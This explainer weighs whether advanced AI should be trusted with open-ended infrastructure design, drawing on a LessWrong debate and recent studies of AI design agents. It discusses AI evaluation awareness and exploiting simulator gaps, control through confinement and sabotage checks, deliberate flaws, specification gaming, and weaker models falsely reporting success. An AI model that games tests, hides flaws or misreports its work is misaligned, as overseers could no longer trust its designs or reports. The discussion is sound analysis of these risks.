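# Whether advanced AI should be trusted with open-ended infrastructure design

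## What is the dispute about?

Infrastructure consists of long-lived physical systems that many people depend on, such as bridges, power grids, water works, reactors and data centres. As AI systems grow more capable, the owners and operators of infrastructure could hand over more of the work of designing, building and repairing it. Even people who share the same worries about advanced AI disagree about open-ended design, in which the AI is given only a purpose ("get road traffic across this river") and chooses both the concept and the details. Some would keep AI out of open-ended design and use it instead to make parts, repair structures and rebuild what people have already designed. Their critics think that this restriction will not hold, that it gives up most of what very capable AI would be good for, or that it is stricter than necessary.

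### An argument about a bridge

The plainest statement of the disagreement is in a long comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the risks of AI. The thread seems to date from February 2024, because one participant refers to OpenAI's mid-February announcement of Sora, a video generator, as two days old. In the thread, Donald Hobson, whose forum profile lists a Cambridge mathematics degree and postgraduate study at Edinburgh, argued with a commenter who had a plan for using robots on a very large scale.

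The discussion began with fusion power. Someone asked whether an AI would be safe if its goal covered only an isolated part of the world, such as a plant that takes in water and produces helium and electricity. Hobson listed harms that such a goal would fail to cover. The commenter proposed shrinking the job by splitting it into short tasks and having both people and other AI systems check each one.

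The commenter would not trust an artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) or a superintelligence (AI that does it far better) to design a new bridge, and thinks the aim should be to make it cheaper to repair existing bridges or replace them using existing designs. The reasoning is partly financial. The commenter says, without giving a source, that design fees are about 10% of the cost of a new bridge and labour is the other 90%, counting the people who make the concrete and maintain the trucks. If robots did between 10% and 95% of that labour, the commenter argues, the same yearly budget would replace many more bridges. The commenter also says that 7% of American bridges need replacing and about 40% need work. Under this proposal, an AI would make parts for repairs, inspect bridges by drone, and turn the drone's photographs into a model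 that load-testing software can read.

The 10% figure probably understates the importance of design, because the design also determines how much steel, concrete and labour go into the other 90%. But even if the figure is quite inaccurate, the commenter is still right that a society could save a lot of money on bridges without ever letting AI choose their shape.

Hobson had made his main objection earlier in the thread, when the commenter imagined asking an AI for a power substation in a building of given dimensions, with nothing special about it, rather like a warehouse. Hobson answered that there is always something special, such as heavy snow, sensitive electronics next door, or bats living nearby. He also doubted the idea of working from a finished specification (the written requirements that a design or piece of work must meet). He thought a specification is roughly right at best when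 work begins, and that the people on the job correct it as they go by talking to one another and trying things out.

After the discussion turned to bridges, Hobson also argued that if a job is so repetitive that an AI can do it without knowing much, an ordinary robot can often do it already, and a superintelligence adds nothing. The commenter's example of a suitable job was taking a finished part out of a computer-controlled cutting machine and putting it on a table. Hobson pointed out that this is minimum-wage work. Most engineering jobs pay better, which suggests that they need more skill, and someone also has to get the machine running again when a part snaps off inside it.

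Neither Hobson nor the commenter was arguing for AI bridge designers, and both thought it would be hard to use anything like Sora to engineer a bridge. Hobson conceded that the scheme might more or less work with a moderately clever AI and people to fix its mistakes, and the commenter conceded that a simulator learned from video probably would not cover repairs. The commenter still believed that society can get vast benefits from AI in bounded roles, where its task, time, resources and reach are limited, and that society should stay at that stage for a long while. Hobson doubted that a job small enough to be safe for a very capable AI would need one. He also doubted that the world is competent enough to stay at that stage when there is so much to gain by leaving it.

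### Two meanings of "context awareness"

The commenter summarized the position as a rule that no one should ever trust a superintelligence with a complex task that requires context awareness. The argument in the thread involves two quite different kinds of knowledge that could both be called "context awareness".

The commenter meant the clues from which an AI could recognise that people are going to build this bridge, and that it isn't an exercise in a training simulator. AI researchers would class this as situational awareness, which is an AI's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is in training, in a test, in a simulation or doing real work. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that involves recognising a test as a test. Hobson's snow, electronics and bats are instead task context, the facts about the site, the machine and the people nearby that anyone needs to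 do the job properly.

A system can know the details of a site without knowing that its work there is real, or the reverse. An engineering student may have a complete survey of a river crossing, including borings and flood levels, and know that nobody will ever build the design. A robot might be certain that it is tightening bolts on a real bridge but not know that a gas main runs behind the girder.

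How much the rule excludes depends on what "context awareness" means. If it means knowing that the bridge is real, the rule excludes very little, because a girder needs the same depth whether or not the bridge is ever built. If it means knowing the task context, the rule excludes nearly all engineering, including repairs, since nobody can decide how to mend a cracked weld without knowing what the weld carries. The proposal makes most sense as an attempt to separate the two. People would give the AI its task context but withhold anything that might show the job is real, for instance by running camera images through a generator so that real scenes have the same flaws as simulated ones.

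That separation is hard because a single fact can serve both purposes. A designer needs weather records to decide how steep to make a roof. The same records help a system that understands the seasons notice when the weather it receives makes no sense, such as scorching sunshine one day and snow the next. Such a mismatch is a simulator gap, which is any difference between simulated and real inputs or physics that a system can detect or exploit. As an example of exploiting a gap, the commenter said that people who play a simulation game for long enough start winning through glitches in the game engine.

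### Six roles for an AI

"Design" and "repair" are also rather imprecise words for this argument. The commenter who would not let an AI design a bridge was happy to have one design a substation, provided that people had already chosen the type of reactor and the dimensions of the building. It helps to rank the possible roles by how much the AI decides, starting with the least.

| Role | Example on a bridge | What the AI decides |
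|---|---|---|
| Repeat a motion | Lift identical railing posts off a saw and stack them | How to grip and move each post |
| Make a part to a drawing | Machine a steel bearing plate to an engineer's drawing | The order of the cuts and the path of the tool |
| Diagnose and repair | Find out why an expansion joint has jammed, then free it or replace it | What is wrong, and which remedy to use |
| Adapt a known design to a site | Fit a standard motorway overbridge to a new crossing on softer ground | Foundations, span lengths, drainage |
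| Redesign within a specification | Draw up a lighter deck that carries the same traffic at the same width | The materials, shapes and joints of the deck |
| Choose and design something new | Get traffic across an estuary | Whether to build a bridge at all, of what kind, and every detail of it |

Making a part from a drawing is the clearest case of working to a specified design, which means that people have fixed the concept, dimensions and materials before the AI starts. Only the last row is open-ended design. Most of the difficulty lies in the rows between, because people have settled some of the choices and left others to the AI.

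Rebuilding an old bridge, which the commenter treats as specified design, can become more open-ended in practice. The old drawings may call for a grade of steel that nobody makes any more, the lorries may be heavier than they were in 1960, and the river bed may have shifted. Somebody has to decide how to handle each change. An AI that made no such decisions would have a different problem, which Hobson raised about fusion reactors. If asked to copy a prototype, it would also copy the accidental features, such as cables twice as thick as necessary because the right grade had not been available the first time.

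Height on the ladder measures freedom of choice. It is a poor guide to danger, since a badly made bearing plate can cripple a bridge that people designed well, and it doesn't track how hard the work is for a machine. The commenter thought robotics was the hard part, because tasks like putting a multimeter on two points, sanding off corrosion or getting at an awkward screw had held up automation for 60 years. The commenter found it strange to imagine a future in which people trust a superintelligence to design a bridge while it still cannot replace a rusty bolt on the underside. But that future would be a problem for the commenter's own policy, because AI would be able to do the forbidden work before it could do much of the permitted work, and the pressure to relax the rule would come early.

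### Four positions

People disagree about whether limits on a very capable system would hold and whether anyone could check the designs it produced. These disagreements lead to four positions.

The LessWrong commenter would limit AI to less open-ended work. It would work in short sessions on jobs that people can define clearly, and it couldn't tell from what it saw whether a job was real. People would still decide what to build, and they would lose little by doing so if labour really is most of the cost.

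Hobson thinks confinement either fails or gives up the benefit. Some problems fall between small tasks. In a later comment, he gave the example of a plumbing robot and an electrician robot, trained separately, neither of which can deal with a tap that gives people electric shocks. In *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, he grants that AI which works on separate small tasks is useful for now, but he considers this compatible with a future in which AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, easily outperform it.

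Others would let AI design anything that people can verify meets its specification without relying on the AI's word. Gerald Monroe, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks an AI could design a medium-sized airliner to a given specification, or an entire chip. He would first give it thousands of test tasks of similar difficulty and check the results for sabotage, and he would give it no information that could distinguish the real task from the tests.

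The most permissive position is that AI designs need only ordinary professional sign-off. A qualified engineer would review the drawings, sign them and take responsibility for them, much as engineers now do with the work of junior colleagues and the output of design software. Neither Hobson nor the commenter defends this position, though it would require the least change from engineering firms.

These positions are more interdependent than a list suggests. Monroe's airliner example depends on both good checking and an AI that cannot recognise a test, so evidence of evaluation awareness would weaken his case as well as the case for confinement. Sign-off verifies a design only when the engineer can test it independently. An engineer who has to rely on the AI's own calculations can still accept the liability, but the signature then adds very little evidence about whether the bridge will stand.

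## What can AI design, build and repair today?

In late 2026, AI systems can do a good deal of engineering design on a computer, and some manufactured chips contain circuits that they redesigned. They are less dependable at civil and structural engineering, and the case that they could carry out physical repairs is weaker still. This matters because the proposal to confine AI to making and repairing things assumes that it will be able to do that work before it can do open-ended design, or at about the same time.

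### Two ways for AI to design

The older method is to search among designs that a fixed set of numbers can describe. Engineers decide which numbers may vary, within what limits, and what the program should improve, and the program tries many combinations. A common version for structures is topology optimisation, which divides the space available for a beam into small cells and decides how much material to put in each one. In its standard form, it looks for the stiffest arrangement under a given load for a given amount of material. The program may find a shape that no engineer would have drawn, but its search doesn't include designs for the building without the beam.

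In *Human-Informed Topology Optimization*, Ha and Carstensen (2023) of MIT let engineers interrupt the automated search for a design. The engineer sets a beam's length, supports and load, watches the shape develop, and marks regions to thicken or thin. In one demonstration, the researchers noticed an area that might fail early and told the program to deal with it. The program removed one strut and strengthened others to compensate. According to Construction Briefing's *AI can design key building elements*, Carstensen said that ten minutes of this gave a much better result than the starting design, while other methods took several hours. She also said that a slower algorithm that modelled the physics more fully might do better still. The study therefore shows that an engineer's judgement can improve a quick automated search, but not that it can improve on the best automated design. In *AI-Guided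 Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures*, Ha, Alam and colleagues (2026) still blamed long computing times and the lack of user interaction for the limited use of topology optimisation.

Radio engineers have built devices designed by a search like this. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes metasurfaces, thin patterned sheets that control radio waves. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a given pattern would respond to each frequency. A search algorithm could then use the network to test candidates quickly enough to find one with the response they wanted. The researchers fabricated three types of surface, aiming to beat published designs with each. For one, a filter, the search produced a design with a bandwidth of 54%. Experiments confirmed that another, an absorber, worked. People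 had chosen the types of surface and the numbers that could vary, so this counts as redesign within a specification on the ladder of roles.

In the newer method, a language-model agent produces drawings or code, runs engineering software on them, and uses the results to try again. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes the same change in chip-design software. The first AI features improved how circuit parts that engineers had already defined were placed and connected, but engineers still ran each tool and decided what to try next. Agents are starting to take over both tasks.

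In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent redesigned a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the computer model but could run only fifteen simulations. It reduced the strain measure by a third, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, stopped improving after a 10% reduction when it started from the original design. When it started from a design the agent had already reworked, it reached 20% below the original. A person still had to write the simulation set-up, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

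The two methods also work well together on power grids. In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) had an agent plan the extra equipment a grid needs before a new project can connect. When the agent called an optimiser to find the cheapest package, the packages cost 33–67% less on average than those it designed alone.

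### Tests on whole engineering jobs

The most demanding recent test is Google's *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 85 jobs of the kind engineering firms bill for, in structural, civil, electrical and mechanical engineering. In one job, the agent has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers without collisions through the ceiling space of a hall containing 128 equipment cabinets. It works from a folder of drawings, spreadsheets and other project documents, some of them out of date or irrelevant. The folders average 61 files across the tasks.

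Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks, and an AI judge marks the answers against their checklists. Most of the other 41 use a formula that rewards good design as well as compliance:

s = 0.4p + 0.6 × G × O′

Here p is the fraction of constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every safety and feasibility constraint, and 0 otherwise. O′ measures how far the design improves on a plain but compliant one, for instance by costing less. A design that meets 91% of its constraints but breaks one safety limit therefore scores only 0.36.

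The best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in the company's coding tool. It averaged 50.6%, and each task took about an hour and cost about $17. It did best on civil engineering (69.9%) and worse on structural (46.6%) and mechanical work (40.5%). When its designs failed, they usually still met nearly all the requirements. On the tasks that engineers and AI had written together, its designs met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of them met every constraint on safety and feasibility. Its scores also varied widely by task, with seven tasks above 90% and two at zero every time.

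This score probably understates how well AI would do on ordinary engineering office work. For the jointly written tasks, Han and colleagues had a strong agent attempt each draft and made the task harder if the agent did too well. But a design can earn partial credit while breaking a safety limit, so a score of 50.6% doesn't mean that half of the designs would be safe to build.

Agents do much better on routine structural analysis when people give them guidance and checks for particular types of structure. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on turning descriptions of ordinary frames, beams and trusses into computer models and calculating how the structures respond to loads. A run passed only if it met every requirement, including matching a reference model member by member and reproducing its response. With only general instructions, agents produced a model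 that passed the first check in 87.0% of runs, but they met every requirement in only 22.0%. Most of the failures were plausible models of the wrong structure. With the added guidance and checks, the pass rate rose to 82.9%, and the best AI model, GLM-5.2, reached 97.3%.

Those are small, well-defined problems. Real structural models often take hundreds or thousands of steps to build, as *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and existing agent systems typically handle only a few. So the 97.3% figure is good evidence that an agent can analyse a simple portal frame, but little evidence that it can analyse a cable-stayed bridge.

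The grid study by Huang and colleagues also included a test of 519 tasks on networks with up to 9,241 connection points. Half of the score depended on the agent both getting the right answer and having a record that showed it ran the right study on the right version of the network. They required both because a correct number can come from memory, a lucky guess or a study of the wrong network. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) takes a similar precaution by using a hidden program to recalculate the physics behind an agent's report. Huang and colleagues' own product came first in their test, so an outside group would need to repeat the test. The product also leaves every calculation to established software, and none of the tasks was a multi-stage study, which engineers usually use to plan a connection.

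### Chips, where agents have gone furthest

Chip designers can simulate a circuit in great detail before manufacture, which gives an agent many chances to find and correct its mistakes. This is partly why the clearest example of an agent-written design that has been manufactured comes from chips. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI says its models proposed changes to Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI. It estimates that these changes reduced circuit area by about 13% in one of the chip's main computing units and 10% in another, and says the changes work in the manufactured chips. It also reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on circuits for AMD's flagship graphics chip, and says AMD has sent some of them for manufacture.

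OpenAI reported these figures for its own models, and the area savings are the design team's estimates. The models' role was also fairly limited. In the AMD work, the specification was unusually complete because each new circuit had to behave exactly like the one it replaced, and the model used standard industry software to check that it did.

SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* describes how Quilter's software laid out the two circuit boards of a Linux computer. An engineer chose the components, specified the connections between them and set the constraints, and the software positioned everything on the boards. Quilter says that the computer started on the first attempt and that an engineer spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the layout, compared with a quoted 428 hours for a similar job without AI.

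AI agents have more difficulty producing a complete design when they have no earlier one to adapt. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) asked agents to design an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. One agent received an existing design to adapt to a new manufacturing process, a second received only the specification, and a third received the specification and a recommended order of work.

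| | Existing design to adapt | Specification only | Specification and order of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first layout | 0.9 hours | 8.9 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Time to pass the final checks | 18.9 hours | Did not pass | 26.8 hours |
| Final circuit area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
| Extra help | None | Human advice and a stronger AI model | A stronger AI model |

All three agents could draw a circuit that met the specification on paper. The existing design mainly helped with the layout. The other two agents had to choose the size and position of each block themselves, and they left too much space. This somewhat supports the view that AI does better when it adapts people's existing work, although each condition had only one agent. The results come from simulations that left out noise and small differences between components, and nobody has made the chips.

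OpenAI asked five models to improve two small open-source processors and, separately, to design equivalent processors from written requirements. All five scored higher when they started from the requirements. But OpenAI suggests that part of the advantage came from leaving out features, such as performance counters, that did little for speed on the test. Designing from requirements gave the models more freedom, and the score didn't count everything a user of the processor might want.

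Agents have also designed entire processors, but most of the claims rest on simulation. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that an agent built by the startup Verkor turned a 219-word specification into a layout ready for manufacture in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor was about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011. According to Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma*, a Swedish account of the project, the agent sometimes reasoned about circuits as if their parts took turns rather than acting at the same time. It also didn't optimise the design until someone told it to, and the processor would need more human work before it could go into production. Even so, AI is much closer to designing Monroe's entire chip than his airliner.

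Another startup, Architect Labs, has a physical prototype. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on its Redwood design, says the company's system went from a written brief to a working version on a reprogrammable chip in under two weeks. Running a small language model, the prototype generated 12.1 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano board generated 28 at about four times the clock speed. The startup's claim to beat Nvidia by 1.75 times is a projection for a finished chip that doesn't exist yet.

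The same company, Architect Labs, has come closest to open-ended design. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes how the company's agents read research papers, built models and chose a new architecture, called Frostbite, for programs the team had selected. Architect Labs says the design does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core, or 3.83 times on programs the agents hadn't used for tuning. Those figures come from simulation, and the company won't identify the conventional core. It deleted the agents' first proposal, which was 141 pages long, once they had produced a more detailed design, because many of the proposal's estimates were far from physically possible.

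*Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tests agents on open-ended mechanical design. It gives them loose requests, such as an alarm that must go off at a certain time, and lets them choose the mechanism. An alarm might use a falling weight or a spring, so whether the weight must be raised or the spring wound before the simulation depends on the design. The study covers 46 families of mechanism and shows a 3D-printed prototype of one design, for getting access to a cup.

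An AI-designed processor that has only passed simulation could still fail in several ways. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports a 2026 industry survey in which only 5% of respondents said their chip was ready for production after its first manufacturing round, down from 14.4% in 2024. The scientist who leads the survey warned against blaming any single cause, but most of these projects presumably had experienced engineers and good simulators.

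### Reactor design: aims and results

The US Department of Energy hopes that AI will design nuclear reactors. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a December 2025 talk in Vienna by Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors. Bahran described software that would explore the full range of possible designs, generate 3D models and analyse how a plant could fail "with minimal human intervention", although he added that people would stay in the loop. He expected design to become several times faster and wanted to connect AI agents to engineering tools to speed up what he called autonomous design. He also wanted AI to shorten licensing and help run the plants, and one of his slides put human intervention in normal operation at less than 5%.

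These are all aims, and 404 Media's account includes no reactor that the software has designed and no measured time savings. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised combining AI-generated safety analysis with so little human involvement, which she said was unheard of in other safety-critical systems. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety expert who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident, or that people would lose the knowledge they need to step in.

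AI has produced results in fusion research, mostly on narrower problems. According to *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* (Agnello, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), trained models can replace some simulations that take hours with estimates that take milliseconds, and AI controllers have worked on several experimental reactors. Designing a power plant is harder because engineers have so little data about the conditions inside one. Few facilities can produce neutrons at the intensity and energies of a fusion plant, so engineers find it very hard to predict how the plant's materials will degrade. Agnello and colleagues warn that trained models are unreliable outside the range of their training data, and often overconfident there. Bahran's programme has an advantage because he plans to use five decades of data on how materials behave under radiation. That advantage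 will shrink if the AI proposes a reactor with unfamiliar materials or operating conditions.

### Making and repairing things

Repeating a motion, the lowest rung on the ladder, needs very little intelligence. Factory robots have repeated fixed movements for decades, and after Quilter's software had laid out its boards, they went through ordinary fabrication and assembly.

The next step is making a part to a drawing. Computer-controlled machines can already follow a cutting path precisely, but AI would still have to plan the job. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a mechanical design program. Fifteen of these were about machining, including choosing the tool, setting up the cuts and simulating how much metal they would remove. A program then checked the saved files. The best of seven agents completed 17.5% of all 200 tasks, compared with 87.0%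 for a human expert. Weaker agents often failed to save a valid file, while stronger ones more often produced parts that looked right but had the wrong dimensions or an internal structure that broke the task's requirements.

The agents in this test had to work from screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. Some of them might do better if they could write code instead, as the agents in the chip projects did, so the 17.5% score partly measures how well they can operate a complicated program. Even a perfect score would not cover the physical work of machining. Somebody still has to clamp the metal, notice when a tool has worn down and clear the sort of breakage Hobson described.

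AI has had mixed results in diagnosis and repair, even when the work is done entirely on a computer. In a separate test based on a commercial chip process, Yoshioka evaluated two models that a university can run on its own servers. The better one, Kimi K3, passed five of the six tasks. Both failed the debugging task, which required them to work out the cause of a fault from its symptoms.

However, the agent that adapted the existing converter did find a fault by itself. The converter's signal quality had dropped by 8 decibels once the simulation included the effects of the wiring. The agent removed one electrical effect at a time and reran the simulation until it found that unwanted coupling between certain wires had caused the drop. It then rearranged the layout and predicted a signal quality of 63.9 decibels, and the next full simulation gave 63.6. The agent that started from the specification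 alone was less successful. A stronger model fixed a timing fault in its design, but the change affected other parts of the circuit and pushed the signal quality just below the requirement.

This kind of diagnosis depends on being able to undo each change. A robot under a bridge can't remove the rust from a jammed joint, check whether the joint moves, and then return the joint to its original state. The robot also has to reach the joint, judge how hard to push and deal with a seized bolt, and none of the software tests measure those skills.

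AI therefore seems to be further along in digital design than in physical repair, although nobody appears to have compared the two on a common test. The difference is clearest in electronics, where AI-written circuits have been made into chips, with ordinary factories doing all the physical work. It is less clear for bridges and buildings, since the best agent still gets only about half marks on structural tasks. AI can also practise design quickly in software. OpenAI's processor tests included 9,881 scored runs, whereas a robot would need a very long time to free that many real bridge joints. Supporters of confinement therefore shouldn't count on AI becoming capable of physical repair before it becomes capable of design.

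## How could a design that does what was asked still cause harm?

In Google's test of engineering jobs, the best agent often broke a safety or feasibility limit on the task's list of requirements. A reviewer who has the list can catch these violations. But a design can also meet every requirement and still hurt people. The list may leave something out, or the designer could have pointed out a danger but wasn't asked. The search for a design may have found a weakness in the test instead of a better design. And a designer with aims of its own might include a flaw on purpose.

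### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The fusion proposal that Hobson criticised on LessWrong would have the AI plan for only one place, such as a warehouse with construction robots, and ignore everything outside it. The AI's goal would mention only water going in and electricity and helium coming out.

Hobson pointed out that a battery and a leaking helium balloon would fit this description. An actual fusion reactor raises a more serious problem, because it will leak some radiation and the AI's plans don't account for the people outside the warehouse. Anyone who thinks of this can add a limit on radiation, but they would then have to think of toxic chemicals, waste heat, and electromagnets strong enough to disrupt the electronics next door. Hobson also listed stranger dangers, such as self-replicating construction machines that escape. He objected that every extra limit depends on a person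 thinking of it, so people would still have to do the hard part of the job.

A missing requirement also makes the AI more likely to choose a harmful design. Suppose it compares two reactors that produce the same electricity, one with thick concrete shielding and one without. The shielding benefits people outside the warehouse, so the AI gives that benefit no weight. But the shielding uses concrete, floor space and the robots' time inside the warehouse, so if the goal gives any weight to cost or speed, the AI will choose the unshielded reactor, even if it has no ill will towards the neighbours.

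The commenter's plan to split the work into small, checked jobs should deal with a hazard in one part, such as a badly insulated cable. The plan does less about hazards that come from the whole plant, such as the total heat it releases into a river, because no single job includes them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) includes real designs with this problem. It collects researchers' accounts of evolutionary search, in which a program generates many candidates, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and repeats. One search produced a system of lenses that performed twice as well as two earlier solutions that had looked optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. According to the paper, this happens because experts don't think to rule out solutions they find ridiculous.

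A requirement can also be listed in the wrong form. When GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, proposed changes to the magnesium stent, two of its three relevant answers made the stent longer. A stent shortens as it expands, and a longer one loses a smaller percentage of its length even if it shortens by the same number of millimetres. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* gives this as the reason for setting the limit on shortening as an absolute length rather than a percentage.

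The same study suggests that knowing what a part is for can prevent some of these failures. Given the stent's original design and test results, the model proposed struts of uniform width, which cut the strain measure by 7.5%. When the researchers gave it the same numbers without the physics, it moved a link away from one of the supports, which avoided a side effect of how the simulation held the stent in place. The change brought no improvement and made the stent shorten 66% more. The researchers repeated the original request and got much the same change, but they tried the version without the physics only once, so this is weak evidence. Still, it fits Hobson's point about snow and bats, that a designer with the task context can fill in some of what the specification leaves out.

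The warehouse AI is therefore close to a worst case, since its planning leaves out the facts it would need. Bridge designers are in a better position because their codes of practice already cover wind, floods, fatigue and much else, often as a result of earlier bridge failures. These codes offer the least protection for unfamiliar kinds of structure, where nobody has yet found out what the code should cover.

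### The question nobody asked

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a different problem in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future language model, for a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as advertised, and he shares the plans online, which soon lets anyone build a thermonuclear weapon at home. He never asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing in his request prompted it to mention the risk.

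Unlike the reactor in the warehouse, this generator does no harm in normal use, but other people could use the plans to cause harm. Wentworth concludes that restricting an AI to actions that people can undo would not make it safe, because nobody can take back published information. An AI that shared no information would be of little use.

He argues more broadly that if safety depends on the user asking the right question, the user has to understand the design well enough to know what to ask. But powerful AI is most valuable on problems that are too complicated for people, where they are least likely to know the dangers.

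Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this seemed too obvious to be worth saying. "Nothing is inherently safe", he wrote, and a knife isn't safe if you give it to a baby. The usual case for tool AI, which answers requests without pursuing goals of its own, is only that it wouldn't work against its users. Shah wanted an argument that the risk was large enough to be worth addressing.

Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft, possibly the B-52, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. He thinks AI systems that are confusing to use will lead to mistakes just as reliably. He also compared safety to rolling dice. Designers who deal with a danger themselves roll once, but if they leave it to users, somebody rolls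 every time the system is used, and eventually a roll goes badly.

Shah accepted that this was clearer but thought it too strong. He said accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people have learned how accidents happen and built tools to prevent them. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, the number of dangerous occasions stays limited. He expected AI to do most of the safety work eventually, but thought people could handle some of it in the short term.

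Suppose the first thousand AI designs cause one serious accident on average, and each later thousand causes half as many as the thousand before. The expected total would stay below two, however many designs people build. That would be a good record for bridges, because a collapse, though terrible, happens in one place and engineers can change the design code afterwards. For garage bombs, even one accident might be too many. Shah's argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary infrastructure than for Wentworth's example.

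Another commenter objected that the story is about misuse, not misalignment (an AI pursuing aims that its users don't share). GPT-N did what its user wanted, and the harm came from making a dangerous technology available to everyone. On this view, the remedies would include keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) private and limiting what the public version can do. When someone proposed restricting such a model to its designers, Wentworth agreed that restrictions were necessary but said they weren't enough, because a small group of well-meaning users could also forget to ask about bombs before publishing the plans. The commenter is right that other people would do the harm, but controlling access to the model wouldn't prevent the oversight that lets them do it.

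Another comment explains why a language model might not warn about a dangerous design. Suppose every easy fusion design can also be used as a bomb, and 99% of the people who invent one notice this and keep quiet, while the other 1% miss the danger and publish. A model that imitates published writing would imitate that 1%. This applies best to a model that only predicts text, since developers can also train a model to point out hazards without being asked.

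The example is far-fetched. As one commenter noted, a design is only one of the things a bomb-maker needs. Materials are hard to get and hard to hide, and the electricity needed to start a fusion reaction would attract attention. The established worry about fusion plants is instead that operators could use the neutrons to make material for fission bombs. ACEE (2016), Princeton University's energy centre, estimates that a 1,000-megawatt plant could make enough for one bomb within a week, after perhaps a few weeks of installing equipment. But inspectors would have a good chance of catching this, because a country that runs only fusion plants has no valid reason to keep uranium or thorium. So a working power plant can have a dangerous second use, but the danger depends largely on materials and inspections, which the story leaves out.

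### Designs that beat the test

An engineer can rarely measure how good a design is before someone builds it, so a search for good designs has to score them with a simulator or a test rig. Both have errors, so a design can score high because it is good or because errors raised its score. A search for the highest score will select for both.

In 1997, a researcher used evolutionary search to find a program that would brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The search almost immediately found nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the solutions applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the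 atoms at the same point. After they corrected their model, the search broke a different law of physics, and they gave up on the collaboration.

Searches that use language models do this too. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a model wrote programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions. The first designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. When the researchers added a check that every panel connects to the ground, the search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels, because the simulator missed some of their shadows. At equal panel area, the best valid design after a second round of corrections collected 2.9% more energy than a structure people had designed in 2012.

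The fault in a floating panel is easy to see, but faults are harder to spot when a design looks normal. In the stent study, the industrial optimiser Tosca was set to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and it cut that stress by 39% from the original design. But strain built up in the fixed areas next to those surfaces, which were not part of its target. The most strained metal reached about 2.7 times the highest strain for which the researchers had data. In their model of the material, stress stopped rising beyond the range of that data, so the optimiser got no warning. The researchers noticed the problem because they also scored each design on a separate measure. They think an expert could have set up Tosca better.

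The AI agent's stent had a milder version of the problem. One of the agent's designs improved the strain measure by 25% in the simulation it used, but by only 14% in a more detailed model it never saw. The worst spot also had 63% less damage, so the design was still an improvement.

Testing real hardware doesn't necessarily solve this. The same collection recounts an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell two signals apart. After 5,000 generations, it did so perfectly, but it worked only at the lab's temperature and depended on quirks of that particular chip. Some parts that seemed disconnected affected how the circuit worked, apparently through electromagnetic effects that a human designer would not have considered. A bridge bearing tested on one sample at room temperature could pass and still have the same weakness.

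Open-ended search also produces good designs. Peter Bentley's program evolved tables by scoring them on whether they had a flat top, stayed upright under a load and were light enough to carry. Someone built one, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. A table is much easier to test than a bridge, though, and its owner will notice a wobble fairly quickly.

The risk is greatest when a search moves beyond the designs its test was made for. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this with aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. A trained model takes about a second to predict how well a wing will perform, whereas the full airflow simulation takes about 30 hours of processor time. The model learned only from simulations that had worked, so its predictions can be too optimistic for wings that the full simulation can't handle. Across all the searches, 4,009 of 6,629 requests to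 the full simulation gave no valid score.

One method searched using only the quick predictions, then ran full simulations of the 32 wings it ranked highest. At medium load, 26% of them got a valid score, and at low load none did. When the search could adjust after each full simulation, the figures rose to 77% and 4%. The search was therefore often recommending wings for which nobody had a reliable result, although a failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing couldn't fly, since some simulations ran out of time.

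### How picking the best design overstates its safety

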